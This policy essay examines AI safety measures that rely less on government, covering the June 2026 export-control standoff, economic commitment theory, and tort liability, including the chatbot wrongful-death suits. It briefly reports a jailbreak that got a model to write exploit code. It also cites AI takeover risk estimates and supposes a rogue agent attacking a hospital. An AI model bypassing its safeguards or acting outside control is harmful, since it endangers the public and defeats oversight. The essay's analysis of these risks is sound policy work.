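# AI safety measures designed to work without reliable government action

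## What does it mean for AI safety to depend on government, and how reliable is government now?

Most proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe rely mainly on government. A legislature passes rules, an agency tests AI models and blocks the dangerous ones, and courts back the agency up. A smaller group of proposals would rely on government less, through lawsuits, compulsory insurance, laws that take effect automatically, private inspectors, and promises that companies cannot easily take back. Their designers assume that government may do nothing, act unpredictably, or reverse its decisions a year later. Whether these measures actually need less from government depends on what counts as needing government in practice.

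The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The exact boundary is hard to draw. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggested counting any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Thomas concedes that it measures the scale of training rather than capability, and proposes that a supervising agency later replace it with a capability test.

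Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI model contributes to mass death or to the collapse of systems a country depends on. The model might help someone build a biological weapon, attack a power grid, or act outside anyone's control.

### Rules before harm, liability after it

Law can address that risk before or after harm occurs. Rules set in advance (*ex ante*) require a developer to take specific precautions, such as testing a model and not releasing it if it fails. Under liability, the developer chooses its own precautions, but if harm occurs, the victims can sue and a court can order the developer to pay. The prospect of paying is supposed to make the developer careful.

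Safety rules and liability need different things from government. Officials have to write a safety rule before the facts are in, revise it as models change, and check that developers obey it. Liability needs courts, and much of its appeal is that courts already exist and hear cases whether or not the president likes them. But a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe, and a developer that could never pay for the damage has less reason to fear being sued. Thomas accordingly lists catastrophic risk among the features of AI that call for intervention before harm occurs. Advance rules are therefore hardest to do without for catastrophic risks, which matter most, and those rules depend most heavily on officials.

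### Four ways government can be unreliable

Government action may never come, or it may come erratically. Officials may decline to enforce it, or a later government may reverse it. A measure that protects against one of these failures can be useless against another.

Congress is the obvious example of government failing to act, despite having many AI bills to consider. In mid-September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a legislature without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. State legislation can also stall. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training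 and exposed them to liability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Waiting may also make later action harder. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites a 2025 model by the political economist Steven Callander, in which policymakers race to learn enough to regulate a new industry before it gains enough political power to shape the rules. The longer they delay regulating in order to learn, the less time they have left to act.

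#### Erratic action: the export controls of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The letter contained no specifics about the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

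A report from Amazon had alarmed officials. Researchers there had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, so that it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every older or weaker model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has the most to gain from this account, though it adds that government testers agreed the model's safeguards were extremely strong.

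Two and a half weeks of talks followed. On June 26 the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 again to a selected group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to work beside government evaluators, and computing power for government research. During the same period, officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as DW reported. Thomas notes that informal negotiation ended both restrictions.

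The government took a widely used commercial product off the market in an evening and obtained stronger safeguards and better access than it had before, which someone who cares mainly about safety might count as a success. But officials had published no standard for when they would step in, what evidence they needed, or what would satisfy them. The next developer therefore cannot tell from the episode which safeguards would have been enough, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials would have stopped a more dangerous model from a company on better terms with the White House. Earlier in the year, Bove recounts, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That proves nothing about the motive in June, but without stated criteria, nobody can rule out that the dispute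 played a part.

Anthropic's own complaint was narrow, since the company said government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

President Trump's public statements have been no easier to plan around. On September 14, he presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). On October 4, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*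 reported that administration officials had already conceded in private over the summer that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

#### Non-enforcement and reversal

Federal law has put few binding duties on frontier developers, so there is little record yet of whether officials would enforce them. The best recent American example comes from a neighboring area of technology policy, the TikTok law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market, and the Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025. Three days later Trump took office and told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, an instruction he then renewed several times while the statute remained law. AI proposals often include little detail about enforcement. Thomas observes that the plans for an industry-run AI standards body do not describe who would check compliance,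 or what would happen when a developer broke a rule or disputed a finding.

The US government has a longer record of reversing its own AI safety measures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above certain computing thresholds, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, lasted less than two years before the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Wallsten writes that the administration "dismantled and repurposed" the institute. The loss was only partial, since CAISI still tests models, and its researchers examined Fable 5's safeguards during the June standoff.

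Both reversals were easy because the measures had a low override cost, meaning the time, votes, money or reputation a government must spend to undo a measure. Undoing them took little more than a signature. A statute is harder to undo. Even so, any government that announces a good policy may later find reasons to drop it, which leads others not to rely on it in the first place. Economists call this the commitment problem.

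### The new Congress and the fight over state law

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Giella (2026) notes in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties overlap. Supporters of regulation already have bills, including an AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Incident Reporting Act. Legislation is therefore much more likely than it was in September.

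A bill still has to get past the president, who said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favor a light-touch bill, and welcomes that. People who want stricter rules could accept this prediction but regret the outcome.

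Much of the argument in Congress will be about preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or a court can infer preemption from the conflict. The federal rule can be a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which overrides weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force.

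So far the administration has tried to displace state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows the attempts:

- In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money.
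- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state laws. No court had settled the question by the end of November. Colorado had already replaced its 2024 act in May with a milder law centered on giving notice, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending.

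Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Both sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan called instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

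Whether federal law sets a ceiling or a floor for state AI rules matters a great deal to anyone who doubts that the federal government will act, because states are the natural backup when it doesn't. If Congress passed a ceiling and a later administration declined to enforce the federal rules, frontier developers would in practice face neither state nor federal rules.

### How much government does a measure need?

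Safety researchers sort plans by how much political will they assume, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did in a 2025 post. His Plan A assumes a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown in AI development. Plan D is close to the present world, with perhaps ten people inside each AI company trying to get safety measures adopted. Greenblatt tentatively estimated the risk of AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

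Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project that recommends a detailed Plan A. In it, the US and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The Japanese site Timewell summarizes the scenario's alternatives as sabotaging China (Plan B), giving up some of America's lead for safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S).

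The percentages are one person's judgment, and the revision shows how uncertain they are. Still, on either set of numbers, more than half of the risk under Plan D would disappear if governments cooperated. That is a strong reason to try to raise political will, and some advocates object to treating it as fixed at all. It is also a reason to ask what can be achieved if political will remains too low.

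Some safety measures don't depend on government. For example, a company can adopt a safety framework on its own, publishing which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. But the company can also withdraw those commitments, as Anthropic did in part in February 2026 when it dropped an unconditional commitment not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards. Wallsten notes that Anthropic cited competitive pressure.

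Other measures need a legislature to act only once, by passing a statute that people outside the executive branch then carry out. For example, Congress could make frontier developers liable for the harm their models cause. Victims would file the suits and judges would decide them, so the law would not depend on a president or agency head choosing to enforce it. Such a law might never pass, though, and a later Congress might repeal it.

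Other measures need repeated government decisions. Under a licensing system, officials must rule on every new model, revise the thresholds, hire testers, and repeatedly ask Congress for money. Most of the plans that the leading AI companies' chief executives published in 2026 are of this kind. According to Axios's summary, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases, modeled on aviation regulation; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight; and OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies.

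If officials get each decision right nine times in ten, and the decisions are independent, the chance that they get ten in a row right is about 35%. One wrong decision need not be fatal, and a regulator that decides often can correct itself, unlike a statute passed once. Wallsten argues that AI moves too fast for any particular regulation to last, and that money is better spent on the ability to assess new developments and adjust to them. Relying on a single enactment gives up some of that ability to learn in return for needing fewer good decisions.

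Several kinds of AI safety measures try to rely less on government, but they may all only move the point at which they depend on government's willingness to act, without reducing that dependence.

- Liability rules make developers pay for harm, in some versions under strict liability, a duty to pay even if one was not careless.
- Compulsory insurance brings in an insurer, which has its own money at stake and so a reason to inspect the developer.
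- Industry pools and government backstops cover tail losses, the very rare losses too large for any insurer or developer to pay.
- Triggers are conditions written into a law or contract whose occurrence brings a rule into force without a fresh vote.
- Sunset clauses end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.
- Insulated agencies have leaders whom politicians cannot easily dismiss, a protection that Thomas says US independent agencies have now lost.
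- Private standard-setters and verifiers write safety rules or check compliance with them, usually under a government license or a supervising agency.
- Self-binding companies write their safety promises into contracts and corporate charters, where breaking them costs more than editing a web page.

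## Can a government bind its own future decisions?

Economists have studied the commitment problem most closely with inflation, where their preferred solution was to have monetary policy set by a central bank that politicians do not control. They then argued for years about whether this solved the problem or only moved it. The same question applies to measures meant to make AI safety less dependent on government.

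### Why a good promise becomes worth breaking

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used the example of a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, because protecting them would cost too much. The government announces that it will not build flood defenses. But if people build houses anyway, it then makes sense for the government to protect them. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees.

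Patents raise the same difficulty. Inventors work harder if they expect a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, consumers do better if anyone can copy it. A government that decided each case afresh would never honor a patent, and people would soon invent less.

In these stories, the government loses one reason to keep its promise because, by the time it acts, people have already made the choices the promise was meant to influence. This happens even though nobody is dishonest or short-sighted and the government wants what its citizens want.

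The inflation version needs a little arithmetic. Suppose that workers and employers agree on wages for the coming year according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labor becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and unemployment falls. If inflation matches expectations, unemployment stays at its usual level, which the government considers two percentage points too high. The government wants to keep the following loss as small as possible:

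loss = π² + (π − πᵉ − 2)²

Here π is actual inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, both in percent. The π² term is the harm from inflation, and the term in brackets is the harm from unemployment, which shrinks as actual inflation rises relative to expected inflation. This is a simple case of the standard model in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which accompanied the two economists' Nobel prize.

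Suppose the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, unemployment does 4 units of harm and inflation does none. But once wages are set, the government can unexpectedly let inflation rise to 1%, which reduces the total harm to 2 units, 1 from inflation and 1 from unemployment.

The public can work this out too, so it stops expecting zero inflation. If it expected 1%, the government would choose 1.5%, so expectations rise until they reach 2%, where the harm from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit. Inflation then matches expectations, unemployment is back at its usual level, and the loss is 8.

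| Outcome | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Government breaks it by surprise | 0% | 1% | 2 |
| Everyone expects a breach | 2% | 2% | 8 |

When everyone expects the government to break its promise, unemployment is the same as when the government keeps it, so the freedom to choose only adds inflation. In the general model, inflation settles at α(1 − k)U/γ, where U is the usual unemployment rate, k is the fraction of that rate the government aims for, α is the effect of surprise inflation on unemployment, and γ is the weight the government puts on avoiding inflation. A government that cares more about jobs therefore ends up with higher inflation without reducing unemployment.

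Concern for its reputation can lead a government to keep its promise. If a breach this year makes the public expect 2% inflation next year, the government gains 2 now and loses an extra 4 next year. It will keep its promise if it values next year at least half as much as this one. A government that expects to lose the next election may value next year less than that and break its promise.

### Handing the decision to someone else

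Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker in the example gives inflation four times the government's weight, inflation settles at 0.5%, and the loss by the government's own measure is 4.25, almost as low as if the government had kept its promise. The drawback is that when an unexpected shock raises unemployment, this banker offsets only a fifth of the shock, while a banker with ordinary preferences would offset half. Rogoff therefore wanted the banker's weight on inflation to be large but not unlimited.

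*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) instead proposes tying the central banker's pay to inflation. In the example, a fine of 4 for each percentage point of inflation exactly cancels the temptation to inflate, so expected inflation falls to zero. The banker still offsets half of any shock.

*Do We Really Need Central Bank Independence?* (Hayo and Hefeker, 2001) explains that a contract that penalizes a central banker is hard to write. Whoever writes it would have to know the banker's preferences and define in advance which shocks justify a response. Someone also has to apply the penalty. New Zealand's system allowed the government to dismiss the central bank's governor for missing the inflation target, but one governor missed it and kept the job.

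The economist Bennett McCallum made a more basic objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). The government would have to enforce the banker's contract, but it is also the party tempted to inflate, so the contract would "merely relocate" the temptation. There is little reason to expect a government that cannot keep a promise about inflation to keep a promise to leave the central bank alone.

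In the example, the government gains 2 by overruling a banker who holds inflation at zero. If the penalty for overruling the banker is below 2, the government will overrule him, and the public will expect it to.

An override cost below 2 still helps. At 0.5, the banker could credibly hold inflation at 1%, for a loss of 5 instead of 8, because overruling the banker would reduce the government's loss by only 0.5. But a cost above 2 may not be enough if people doubt the banker from the start. If they have set wages expecting 2% inflation, a banker who insisted on zero would cause a loss of 16, which the government could cut to 8 by stepping in. The government's gain from overruling the banker would then be 8 instead of 2, purely because people expected it to do so.

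Something similar could happen with AI rules. Developers who expect officials to postpone a testing deadline may not prepare for it, and officials would then have to either postpone it or shut down products that people use every day.

### What makes a delegate expensive to override

Most replies to McCallum are based on delay. A surprise burst of inflation only helps until workers renegotiate their wages, so a slow procedure can remove the benefit of overruling the bank. Rogoff had already argued in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a 1986 conference paper, that a central bank's charter is useful even if Congress can revoke it, provided that revoking it takes time. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini gave McCallum a similar answer in 1997, writing that changing the institution has to be costly only for as long as existing wage contracts last (quoted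 in Rotondi's *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, 2000).

*Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* (Giordani and Spagnolo, 2001) describes how political institutions can slow a government's renegotiation of its central bank's terms, reduce what the government gains from it, or rule it out. The paper gives the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. The bank's statute is part of a treaty that member states can ordinarily change only by unanimous agreement.

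Delay of this kind depends on disagreement among legislators. Rogoff pointed out that if a whole legislature wanted to reverse the central bank, nobody would use the procedures for stalling. Similarly, in a model by Peter Moser, which Hayo and Hefeker describe, delegation is credible when two legislative bodies can veto each other and want different things. Moser found that countries with strong checks and balances had more independent central banks. But Etienne Farvaque, using a similar measure, found less independent central banks in countries with two legislative chambers, so the evidence is unsettled.

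The wording of a law is a poor guide to how hard it is for a government to override it. In 1956, the German chancellor Konrad Adenauer threatened to change the central bank law because he disliked the bank's policy. Hayo and Hefeker report that he gave up for fear of a public outcry, although the bank's independence rested on an ordinary statute. In Belarus, the central bank was highly independent on paper, but the government jailed the bank's president. Governments can also take away legal independence. *Central bank independence in Latin America* (2022) counted 13 clear reversals in the region between 1970 and 2019.

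A delegate that is never overruled is not necessarily independent. In a 1992 model by Susanne Lohmann, the government can overrule the central bank if it accepts a penalty, but it never does, because in a severe crisis the bank gives in first. The White House could likewise go years without overruling an AI regulator because the regulator never blocked a model the White House wanted released.

Higher override costs can even weaken a promise that rests on reputation. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, assumed that bigger changes to the banker's terms cost the government more. Giving that cost the same weight as inflation in the example cuts the gain from breaking the promise from 2 to about 0.67. But the cost also restrains the government after it has lost the public's trust, so the extra loss in the following year falls from 4 to 0.8. To keep its promise, the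 government now has to value next year at least five-sixths as much as this one, up from half.

Rotondi replied that Jensen had left out the banker's reputation. A banker with a reputation for low inflation holds down expectations whatever the government says, which makes interfering less attractive. Overriding the banker then needs to be fairly difficult, but not prohibitively so. A later paper, *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, found that delegation can allow governments to reach zero inflation when they are too impatient to do so directly.

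#### When the best policy is not known in advance

*How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008), the reply most relevant to AI, accepts McCallum's premise. It assumes that a government has exactly the same means of protecting a delegate as of protecting a specific policy. In Perino's model, the government promises to pay a firm if a project succeeds, but afterward it would rather not pay. It can choose how much to spend on writing the promise into law, and breaking the promise later costs the same amount again. The firm believes only promises that would cost the government less to keep than to break.

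Suppose the government can instead let an official decide the payment, and that the official, unlike the government, still cares about the firm's incentives once the work is finished. If everyone knows from the start what the project is worth, delegating the decision changes nothing, and McCallum is right.

In Perino's model, a project's value may become clear only after the government has delegated the decision to an official. The official can then offer less for a project that turns out to be worth little, while a fixed promise cannot adjust. Delegation doesn't create commitment by itself, but this flexibility makes commitment more valuable to the government, so it spends more on making the arrangement hard to reverse.

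Perino's result assumes an official who is free of the government's temptation and responds at least somewhat to new information. In the model, an official whom the firm has partly captured behaves like one who underreacts to bad news. An official who ignores news altogether has no advantage over a fixed promise.

### Constitutions and the power of later legislatures

A constitution might provide a stronger guarantee, but it can't enforce itself, and the people it restrains control the budget, the police and the army. In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the law professor Daryl Levinson asked why political actors obey constitutional limits at all. If they obey only while it suits them, writing a commitment into the constitution again leaves unsolved the problem of how to make the government keep it.

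Part of Levinson's answer was that people build careers, organizations and plans around existing arrangements, and will fight to keep them. Rogoff's answer was reputation. He argued that people leave a constitution in place because they expect revoking it to lead to something uncertain and probably bad. He added that tying one rule to many others can protect it, since breaking it then endangers them all.

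On either account, constitutional rules differ from ordinary laws only in degree. A statute can also acquire defenders. Auditors, insurers and state officials whose work depended on an AI safety law would lobby against its repeal, though they would have the same reason to defend it even if it did nothing for safety.

An ordinary legislature cannot prohibit its successors from repealing a law. The US Supreme Court stated the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810, and the British Parliament follows a similar rule. Lawyers call attempts to get around this rule legislative entrenchment. Congress could not pass an AI safety act that banned its own repeal, or that required a two-thirds vote of a future Congress to amend it.

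A constitutional amendment could bind a government's future decisions, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Putting rules about a changing technology in the constitution would also be risky. Rogoff noted that the drafters of a monetary amendment could not foresee every kind of shock, and that a vague escape clause would invite abuse.

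Ordinary statutes have some protection against repeal. Repeal requires the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. These obstacles, which now keep AI bills from passing, would also make an AI law harder to repeal.

The government can also make commitments that are expensive for a later Congress to break. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators promised favorable accounting treatment to investors who took over failing savings institutions, and in 1989 Congress ended it. Congress was free to change the law, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

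### Four questions for any measure

The argument about central banks suggests four questions to ask of any measure that is supposed to rely less on government:

1. **Who must enact it?** Some measures need a new statute, and others work under existing law or by private agreement.
2. **Who must set it off?** It might be an official who has to declare an emergency, an injured person who files a lawsuit, or a date in the text of a law.
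3. **Who must enforce it?** A rule that takes effect automatically still needs somebody to act when a company ignores it.
4. **What does it take to undo it?** This is the override cost, and it covers ignoring a measure as well as repealing it.

The TikTok law was strong in three respects. Congress had enacted it, a deadline in the statute triggered it, and only another act of Congress could repeal it. But the Justice Department was responsible for enforcing it, and the president told the department to hold off. How hard a measure is to override depends on the easiest way around it, which in this case was an instruction from the president.

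The questions also help distinguish moving the dependence from reducing it. Suppose a law moves the power to block AI models from the president to an agency head, whom the president can dismiss at will. The agency head now makes the formal decision, but the outcome still depends on the president's willingness. If dismissal required a public hearing and took months, the dependence would be somewhat smaller, provided the delay outlasted the president's reason for interfering.

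### Where the comparison with inflation is weak

In Kydland and Prescott's model, a government breaks its promise even though its goals haven't changed. Much of the instability in US AI policy has a simpler cause, which is disagreement between administrations. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI because he disagreed with it. Making policies hard to override would slow this kind of reversal too, but the case for doing so is weaker because it would bind the winners of the next election, who may fairly object, rather than protect a government from a temptation it foresees in itself.

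AI policy has a closer parallel in an argument about timing. McCallum never opposed central bank independence, but in the 1990s he thought central bankers could simply recognize that trying to surprise people with inflation was futile, and stop. *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?* (McCallum 1996) explains this view. *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum 2010) then defends independence on the ground that looser money raises output and employment within two or three months, while the inflation arrives after a year or two. Impatient politicians will therefore loosen too often, even if they fool nobody. Relaxing an AI safety test also brings quick benefits, such as an earlier release and a lead over China, and any disaster comes later.

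Reputation is likely to do less for AI safety than for inflation. In the example, the government keeps its word because it will need the public's trust next year. If officials thought there was only a 40% chance that the situation would recur, the expected punishment would be 1.6, less than the 2 they gain by breaking the promise, however patient they were. A catastrophe might happen only once, and a government that gave way just before it would have no later round in which to suffer for it. Less dramatic decisions do recur with each new model, so officials could build a record of enforcing the rules. I doubt

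 that such a record would tell developers much about a case where blocking one model seemed to mean losing the lead to China.

Central banks also have a measurable target. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month, so the public can quickly see a broken promise, and Walsh's fine can be tied to those figures. AI safety has no comparable index, and a year without a catastrophe might be due to effective regulation or to luck.

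The right policy for AI is also much less certain than the right rate of inflation. By Perino's reasoning, this uncertainty favors a well-informed delegate over a fixed rule, if the delegate can resist both the government and the companies. It also makes it more dangerous to adopt policies that are hard to override, because mistakes become hard to correct too. In June 2026 the government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models 18 days after imposing them. If lifting them had required an act of Congress, they might still be in force.

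## Can lawsuits make AI developers careful?

An injured person can sue an AI developer today without waiting for Congress or the White House. State judges made most of tort law, the law under which people sue over harm, and they extended it to railways and cars before legislatures wrote rules for them. The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

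Lawsuits need little from officials. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so nobody has to fund an agency. Once a case survives its first stage, the court can make a company hand over internal documents, a process called discovery. The president could tell the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law, but he can't give orders to a plaintiff's lawyer. Plaintiffs still need a working court and, in nearly every case, a harm that has already happened.

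### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts down the emergency room, and a patient dies. The family's most obvious claim is negligence. It is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, as the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains. The family would have to prove four things:

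1. The developer had a duty to take care not to injure people like the patient.
2. It broke that duty by leaving out a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken.
3. The omission caused the death.
4. The family suffered a loss for which courts award damages.

The second step is likely to be the hardest. The family has to name a specific precaution, and courts don't accept "you should not have built the model" as one. The company also holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, calls this an impossible burden. Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic, and expects discovery to turn up enough evidence to reach a jury if a model's behavior is sufficiently outrageous. But the cost of discovery lowers settlements and deters some victims from suing. He would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, as courts already do for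 some defective products.

The duty requirement also limits negligence claims when nobody is physically hurt. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot talks to a child in a sexual way, the victim usually can't recover anything under existing negligence law, because the duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm is narrow. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend that duty to cases where the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Criminal law has a similar gap, because the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself.

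#### Product liability and strict liability

In a product liability claim, the family would argue that the model's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. Some of these claims are strict, so the manufacturer's carefulness is no defense. But when Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026, no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts treated it as a product, product law generally covers things that a company sells or distributes. It would miss a model that was stolen or that escaped while its developer was using it internally, which are among the scenarios that worry safety researchers most.

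Courts also apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, which remain seriously dangerous even when everyone takes care. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model bill that would treat frontier AI the same way, so a developer would pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, defect or industry practice. At a Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

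Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability could keep useful models off the market. Suppose a model is worth $300 million to society, of which the developer collects $50 million, and it carries $100 million of expected harm that no reasonable precaution would remove. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $50 million by releasing the model, although society would gain $200 million. Under negligence, the developer would release the model, because it would not be liable for harm that remained after reasonable precautions.

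The University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil, the best-known advocate of AI liability, addresses this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He proposes rewarding such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. That may be sound economics, but it again relies on a government program, which has to pick the right recipients every year. His other argument for strict liability is better suited to a world with weak government. A court applying strict liability doesn't have to work out what reasonable care means in a field where nobody knows how to make very capable models safe. A developer that pays for every injury also has a reason to invent new precautions, while under negligence it mostly has to match established ones.

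#### Causation and damages

Even under strict liability, the family must prove causation. Victims may not even know that an AI system was involved. *Liability rules and standards*, a report by the US government's NTIA, describes this problem for people turned down by employers or lenders. If a business deployed the agent that attacked the hospital, it may be unclear whether that business or the developer is to blame. Developers often use contracts to shift the cost to their business customers, according to the Future of Life Institute, but such contracts don't normally bind a stranger like the patient. Under a California statute, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

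Some causal chains are too long for courts to assign liability. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model, and Chinese laboratories learn enough from it to catch up. This pushes a competitor to cut corners, and the competitor's model then hurts someone. No court could plausibly hold the first company liable for that injury.

A family that proves its case receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss. Courts can add punitive damages, but traditionally only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness.

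### The chatbot cases

The largest group of AI injury suits so far concerns chatbots and their users. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its chatbots expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the ruling as part of a trend toward regarding AI systems as products.

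Other families followed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and helped him draft a suicide note. Their claims, listed in JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*, include wrongful death, as well as strict liability and negligence for both defective design and failure to warn. Seven more suits were filed against OpenAI in California courts on a single day in November. In December, First County Bank sued over a man's killing of his mother, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her.

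In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also meant that no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other courts may therefore find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it. According to Stanciuc, legal experts told Bloomberg in October 2026 that it was still unclear who would pay when an AI agent went rogue.

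The lawsuits may have made the companies more careful. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raine complaint, and Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. But senators and the Federal Trade Commission were pressing the same companies in the same months, and bad publicity would have hurt them with or without a lawsuit, so the changes can't be attributed to the suits alone.

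The plaintiffs in these cases also have advantages. The victims are identifiable, the chat logs survive, and a company like Google can pay the damages. A lawsuit over an engineered pandemic would have none of these advantages.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

A developer that caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe would be judgment-proof, meaning it would have too few assets to pay the damages, and there might be no functioning court to award them. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay earlier. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

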